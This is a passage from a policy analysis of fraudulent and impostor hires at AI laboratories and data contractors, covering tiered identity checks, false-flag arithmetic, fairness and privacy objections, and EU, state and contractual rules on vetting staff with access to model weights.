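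A lender who stays close to the computer can pass all these checks. An unscheduled call about yesterday's work would be harder to pass, because the lender would need a briefing every day. Platforms can also look for the warning signs in the governments' July 2026 alert that don't involve faces, such as several accounts opened with the same document or a payment account in someone else's name.

Employers could catch more fraudulent hires by sharing information about suspicious applicants. Help Net Security reports that, of the 27 suspected personas that reached onboarding in Material Security's data, 18 were going through hiring elsewhere at the same time. A shared warning list might have exposed some of them, but a mistaken entry could shut an honest person out of many companies at once.

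### Matching the checks to the access

An AI company can't give every annotator the scrutiny it gives an engineer who handles model weights. Kim recommends stricter identity checks and tighter access for contractors who work on source code than for people who write marketing copy. Applied to AI developers and data contractors, the same principle might produce four tiers:

| Role | Before access | While working | What the account can reach |
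|---|---|---|---|
| Gig annotator | Document and selfie check, compared with other applicants' documents and payment details | Selfie checks at random times | Assigned tasks on one project |
| Data contractor's project lead | The same, plus independently verified references and a meeting in person | A second person approves hiring and unusual payments | That lead's projects, and no other client's |
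| Product engineer | In-person interview with a practical test, and a laptop collected in person | Device monitoring and a fresh identity check before access increases | Product code and test data, but not research code |
| Person with access to weights | All the engineer's checks, plus a period of supervised office work | Regular work in the office and close monitoring | Weights through restricted tools, with egress limits and approval by two people |

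The lead needs more checks than an annotator because a fraudulent lead could bring in other people. Some annotators should also move up a tier, because someone who writes code for a small, secret project can do more harm than someone who labels photos, even if both have the same kind of contract.

Staff who come through a supplier should go through the checks required for the access they receive, because Okta judges that suppliers may vet them less rigorously than the client would vet its own hires.

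Limiting access protects the company from impostors its checks miss. Suppose, for illustration, that one hire in 500 is an undetected impostor and that 1,000 people can open the weights. The chance that at least one of them is an impostor is 86%. If better checks reduce the rate to one hire in 5,000, the chance falls to 18%. If the company instead keeps the old checks and cuts the number of people with access to 50, the chance falls to about 10%. Doing both reduces it to 1%.

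The same limits restrain genuine employees who decide to steal, such as the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, who would have passed even a perfect identity check.

### How many flagged workers would be impostors?

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when impostors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a data contractor has 50,000 workers, 250 of them impostors, and uses a check that flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest workers. The check would flag 225 impostors and 995 honest workers.

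| | Impostors | Honest workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 995 | 1,220 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 48,755 | 48,780 |
| Total | 250 | 49,750 | 50,000 |

Only 225 of the 1,220 flags are correct, or about 18%. If the contractor suspended everyone flagged, it would wrongly suspend 995 people, more than four for every impostor. With 25 impostors instead of 250, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

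If a second check on the flagged workers had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 202 impostors and 20 honest workers flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But the mistakes would often be related. An honest worker who travels and uses a VPN might fail two different location checks for the same reason. A conversation with a reviewer is more likely to reveal that reason. At half an hour per worker, reviewing all 1,220 would take 610 hours, or about 15 weeks for one full-time employee.

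The warning signs in common use are probably much less precise than this invented check. *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano,' make sure he's not actually 'Dave'* (North Texas e-News, 2026), a screening company's press release, repeats a Fortune figure that 47% of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States show patterns associated with the North Korean schemes. An employer that rejected them all would lose nearly half its applicants. The company's founder warns against treating every remote developer as a suspect.

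Employers can measure the error rates of their own checks. Okta suggests sending simulated North Korean applicants through the hiring process. Employers would also need to run the checks on workers they know to be genuine, because simulated applicants can't show how many honest people the checks flag.

Flagged workers can keep their jobs while they are under review. A contractor could keep an annotator on low-risk tasks, and an engineer could work on public code. This is safer where access is already narrow, so good access limits also let a company treat flagged workers more fairly.

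### Objections to stricter checks

Checks can discriminate against some groups of honest workers even if nobody intends it. The July 2026 alert lists unnatural phrasing as a warning sign but also notes that language models can help North Koreans write convincing profiles. An impostor can use one to fix the English, while an honest immigrant who writes without help looks suspicious. Suppose 10,000 of the 49,750 honest workers in the example belong to such groups, and a check flags 6% of them and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%, but these workers, a fifth of the honest workforce, receive 60% of the wrongful flags.

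Nationality is a poor guide to fraud. The Australian employer's workers posed as Chinese, Flare found recruits from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, and the people who lend identities in the United States are often Americans. An employer can test the applicant's claims instead. Someone who says they live in Leeds should be able to collect a laptop there, whatever their accent. Everyone in the same role should face the same checks, and the employer should compare how often it wrongly flags each group. Document-checking software needs particular care, because good results on Maryland and California licences are weak evidence of how well it handles a Kenyan passport.

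AI companies could also lose foreign talent if they require in-person checks. A large laboratory could verify people at an office in their own country or pay a local firm to do it, but some capable people would still drop out because they live far from any office or can't easily get documents. The loss would be worst in annotation, which needs speakers of many languages, and excluding those workers could push more of them towards rented accounts. That is a good reason not to require an in-person check for the lowest tier.

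Cost is another reason to focus in-person meetings on the people with the most access. If a meeting cost $200, meeting all 50,000 contract workers would cost $10 million, while meeting the 500 with the most access would cost $100,000. The delay would matter to data contractors, which may want someone to start within the hour. It matters less for an engineer who will stay for years, and a start-up can probably afford to fly an engineer in before giving them access to nearly everything it has.

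The strongest objection is that the checks create stores of the identity documents that impostors need. The Nisos cell bought identity packages and accounts for $20 to $200 each. The suits over Mercor's breach allege that such documents leaked. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) also reports an allegation that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks and other vetting data with partners. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. One of the suits relies on an Illinois law that requires consent for AI analysis of video interviews and sets rules for deleting the recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

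Outsourcing the checks to a specialist shifts some of the risk to that company but does not remove it. HR Dive reports that DISA Global Solutions, a background-screening company, disclosed a breach in early 2025 that affected more than 3.3 million people.

Deleting all records after an identity check would protect workers best, but it would prevent the comparisons that exposed the two sets of documents in Australia and the shared room in Mercor's interview videos. A company could delete the document images and keep only a few details, such as the issuing office, the issue date, and the time and camera model of the photo. Those details would have been enough to connect the Australian pair. To detect later that someone else is doing the work, the company would still need some record of the original worker's face, which the worker can't replace if it leaks.

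## What do laws, laboratory policies and contracts require?

Most of the checks described above are voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is also voluntary, and its rule on vetting hires covers only those who could gain access to a model's weights. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they protect weights from insiders, but let them choose the method. None of these texts calls for data contractors to check their annotators.

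American employment law requires employers to examine identity and work-permission documents for every new employee, but not for independent contractors. The workers who held American staff jobs under stolen names evidently got past this check.

### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for "background checks on employees and contractors that have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control who can open them. The rule covers suppliers' staff, and it also covers people who don't have permission to access the weights but might reasonably obtain access. A help-desk contractor who can reset a researcher's password might fit that description, so a developer would be wise to check that person too.

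The rule doesn't define a background check. A criminal-record search on "Andrew M." would arguably meet the wording, even if someone else were applying in his name. But the rule's stated aim is to protect model weights from people who seek access by getting hired, and signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these developers, could therefore argue that a check must verify the applicant's identity.

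Signatories also restrict the sharing of devices and accounts, review at least every six months who can use the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", a term the chapter also does not define. A laptop farm breaks the rule against sharing devices, but the rule helps only if the company can detect the farm. A developer can replace any measure the chapter lists with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change in a report to the AI Office.

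The chapter protects weights much better than it protects training methods. The background-check rule doesn't cover a researcher who can read the training code but can't reach the weights. It also doesn't cover annotators, because their answers affect the weights only through training that the developer carries out. The measure relevant to annotators is a separate one, under which signatories check training data for signs of tampering.

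Samwald and colleagues also exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for protecting weights, since a thief could download a better model for free. But it leaves out many small AI companies, which may still hold valuable code and customer data.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the vetting rule, and Meta isn't listed. The EU's AI Act binds all of these companies if they offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The code is one way to show that they comply, but Meta would have to show it by other means. The Act's own security duty is much more general than the code's measures.

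### What three American states require

The three state laws place their main duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A data contractor that only supplies examples doesn't meet this definition, however large it is, and neither does a start-up with a dozen engineers.

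California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", and a fraudulent hire is an internal party.

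New York later amended its RAISE Act to follow California more closely and adopted the same clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 imposes a similar duty, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
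| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework must cover insiders who could take or change weights | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Background or identity checks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developer must report stolen weights | Only if someone dies or is injured, within 15 days | Same condition, within 72 hours | Same condition, within 72 hours |

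The Illinois column mostly follows a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage, so the enacted law may differ in some details. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the same starting date for the audits in the enacted law.

None of the three states sets a minimum standard for dealing with insiders. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A developer that promises to meet everyone with access to the weights in person therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" screening. New York's demand for detail discourages vague promises, but developers may black out passages to protect their security, and passages about insiders are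 obvious candidates.

A million dollars is also small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Enforcement may still be fairly active in New York, where the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The Illinois audit is the first of these duties that would let an outsider inspect the records. The auditor sees the unredacted framework, judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to an in-person identity check for all 50 people with access to the weights, but skips five of them. An auditor who checked the records of 20 of the 50, chosen at random, would have a 93% chance of finding at least one missing check.

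The audit wouldn't show whether an applicant had fooled the person who carried out a completed check. If the framework promised only appropriate screening, the auditor would have little to test. A fraudulent hire could also gain access by working for the auditor, whose staff read material that most of the developer's employees never see. The Illinois bill lets the developer require auditors to work on its premises and take no copies.

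Developers will rarely have to report a fraudulent hire under these laws. Suppose a North Korean IT worker copied a laboratory's model weights and a hacking group used them to steal cryptocurrency. Nobody would have died or been injured, so the clause covering those harms would not apply. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include property losses above $1 billion, but for cyberattacks and thefts it applies where the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Even a theft above $1 billion might not have to be reported if human hackers directed the model throughout.

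The European code is stricter on this point. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That would presumably include the theft of a leading model's weights, but probably not a case where a worker only drew a salary. In all four places, a laboratory that found such a worker could probably dismiss them without telling the AI regulator, which is another reason the lack of public reports reveals little.

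### What the laboratories' own policies add

The state laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so what the laws require depends on which attackers each framework covers. The level 3 security standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, did not cover state attackers or employees with lasting access to systems that process weights, so a North Korean infrastructure engineer would have been outside it on both counts.

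Two months later, the European code required its signatories, including Anthropic, to name the attackers they intend to withstand. In the code, Samwald and colleagues list outsiders who don't work for a state, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". They don't specify how skilled or well placed the insiders must be, so a developer could name insiders and still plan only for a support worker who tries to open a restricted folder.

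The list doesn't name states, but a developer could hardly call North Korean workers unexpected after 11 governments warned companies about them in July 2026. A policy that treats "state attackers" and "insiders" as separate groups could still miss someone who is both. To cover these workers, a laboratory would have to include state-directed people with valid accounts in its policy and make clear whether the policy also applies to suppliers' staff.

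OpenAI's June 2024 description instead set out restrictions on accounts, such as requiring several people to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights. These restrictions apply to an impostor as much as to anyone else, whether or not the company anticipated that kind of attacker. But they don't commit the company to withstanding any particular attacker, so an outsider can't easily judge whether they are enough.

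Google signed the code, so for each of its most advanced models it has to send the AI Office a report describing the attackers it has chosen to defend against and its defences. Meta did not sign, so it has no such duty under the code. Both companies easily exceed the revenue threshold in the state laws, so if their models pass the computing threshold, California already requires both to publish a framework that addresses insiders.

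### Between the laboratory and its data contractor

When a laboratory buys training data, the contract mostly determines who is responsible for checking workers' identities. The contractor registers the workers and is normally the only company that sees their identity documents. If a registered worker rents out their account, the person doing the work has no agreement with the contractor or the laboratory.

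| What the laboratory needs to know | Who knows without a special clause | What a clause could require |
|---|---|---|
| Who registered the account? | The contractor or its identity-checking company | Minimum checks, and a right to test them |
| Who is doing the work now? | The contractor, and partly the laboratory if the work takes place on its own platform | Repeated checks during the project |
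| Has the contractor found an impostor? | The contractor | Notice within a fixed time, even if nothing seems to be missing |
| Which answers did the impostor write? | Whoever keeps the task records | An account label on every answer |

The notice clause needs careful wording. A promise to report "security incidents" may not cover an annotator dismissed for using someone else's passport, since that person had permission to see the tasks. The contractor could reasonably treat the case as a breach of its terms of use and not report it, particularly if it feared losing a large client.

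Labelling each answer with the account that wrote it would make the notice useful. If an impostor wrote five answers a day for 60 days, the laboratory could pull out those 300 and have someone review them. Without labels, it might have to recheck all 10,000 answers in the project or train on them unchecked. Labels would also help a signatory of the European code check its training data for tampering. A code number for each account would be enough, so the labels needn't reveal names.

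A client that audits the contractor's identity checks should start with the workers on its own project. In the earlier example of 50,000 workers and 250 impostors, a random sample of 200 would contain one impostor on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Meeting all 40 programmers on a sensitive project would cost about $8,000, at $200 each, and would cover everyone who could see that client's work.

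The Illinois law might affect a data contractor indirectly, through the developer's audit. The auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the law's duties fall on the developer, so the auditor probably couldn't demand the contractor's files unless the developer had a right to them. US sanctions affect contractors more directly because they forbid American companies to pay North Korean workers. This gives contractors their own reason to check identities, but it doesn't provide the laboratory with any information.

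### Could governments do some of the checking?

Governments could vet the few people with access to a leading model's weights for security clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include clearances in RAND's highest level of protection for training methods. Officials can check an applicant against passport, immigration and intelligence records that no employer can see, which would make an invented or stolen identity much harder to use.

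Recent cases suggest that clearances alone are not enough. One of the facilitators in the Massachusetts scheme held a Secret clearance, and the North Korean whom the FBI found working for a federal agency had probably come in through a supplier. A clearance establishes who someone is, but a cleared person can still lend their identity or laptop. Requiring clearances could also shut out foreign researchers and give the state a veto over private research jobs, and rejected people might not be told why. These drawbacks might be acceptable for 50 posts but would be much harder to justify for a whole research staff.

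A narrower service would confirm only that a document's number, name and photo match the issuing authority's record. This would catch the altered driving licences that Huntress and Nisos described, without investigating anyone's private life. It wouldn't stop people from willingly lending their identities, and an American agency couldn't confirm most foreign documents. It would also give the government a record of who was applying for sensitive jobs, unless the system hid the employer's name.

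Sharing known personas is cheaper and has worked at least once, when Exabeam first noticed its North Korean hire because his username matched a list. But sharing names alone is less useful because they are cheap to replace. The cell that Nisos investigated paid at most $200 for an identity package, so replacing 100 exposed personas would cost it no more than $20,000, equal to two months of one worker's quota in the Missouri case.

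Delivery addresses, payment accounts and device records are more useful because several personas often share them. The FBI's searches in Texas found fewer than five devices per suspected laptop farm on average, so sharing one address might alert several employers. Investigators may have good reasons to withhold the address for a while. If the FBI told every employer at once, the sudden loss of several jobs would alert the facilitator, who could destroy evidence before a search. An employer with a North Korean worker would need the warning sooner, particularly if the worker had access to model weights.

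A shared list could also harm victims of identity theft. The real Andrew M. would be on it because someone had stolen his identity, and an employer that rejected every match would harm him again. The entry should instead include an instruction to arrange a meeting with the applicant, which the real Andrew M. could easily attend.

Lawmakers are also considering wider use of audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. Licensing could keep out auditors who approve developers without proper scrutiny, but it would improve protection against fraudulent hires only if the licence conditions covered personnel checks, including checks on the auditors' own staff.
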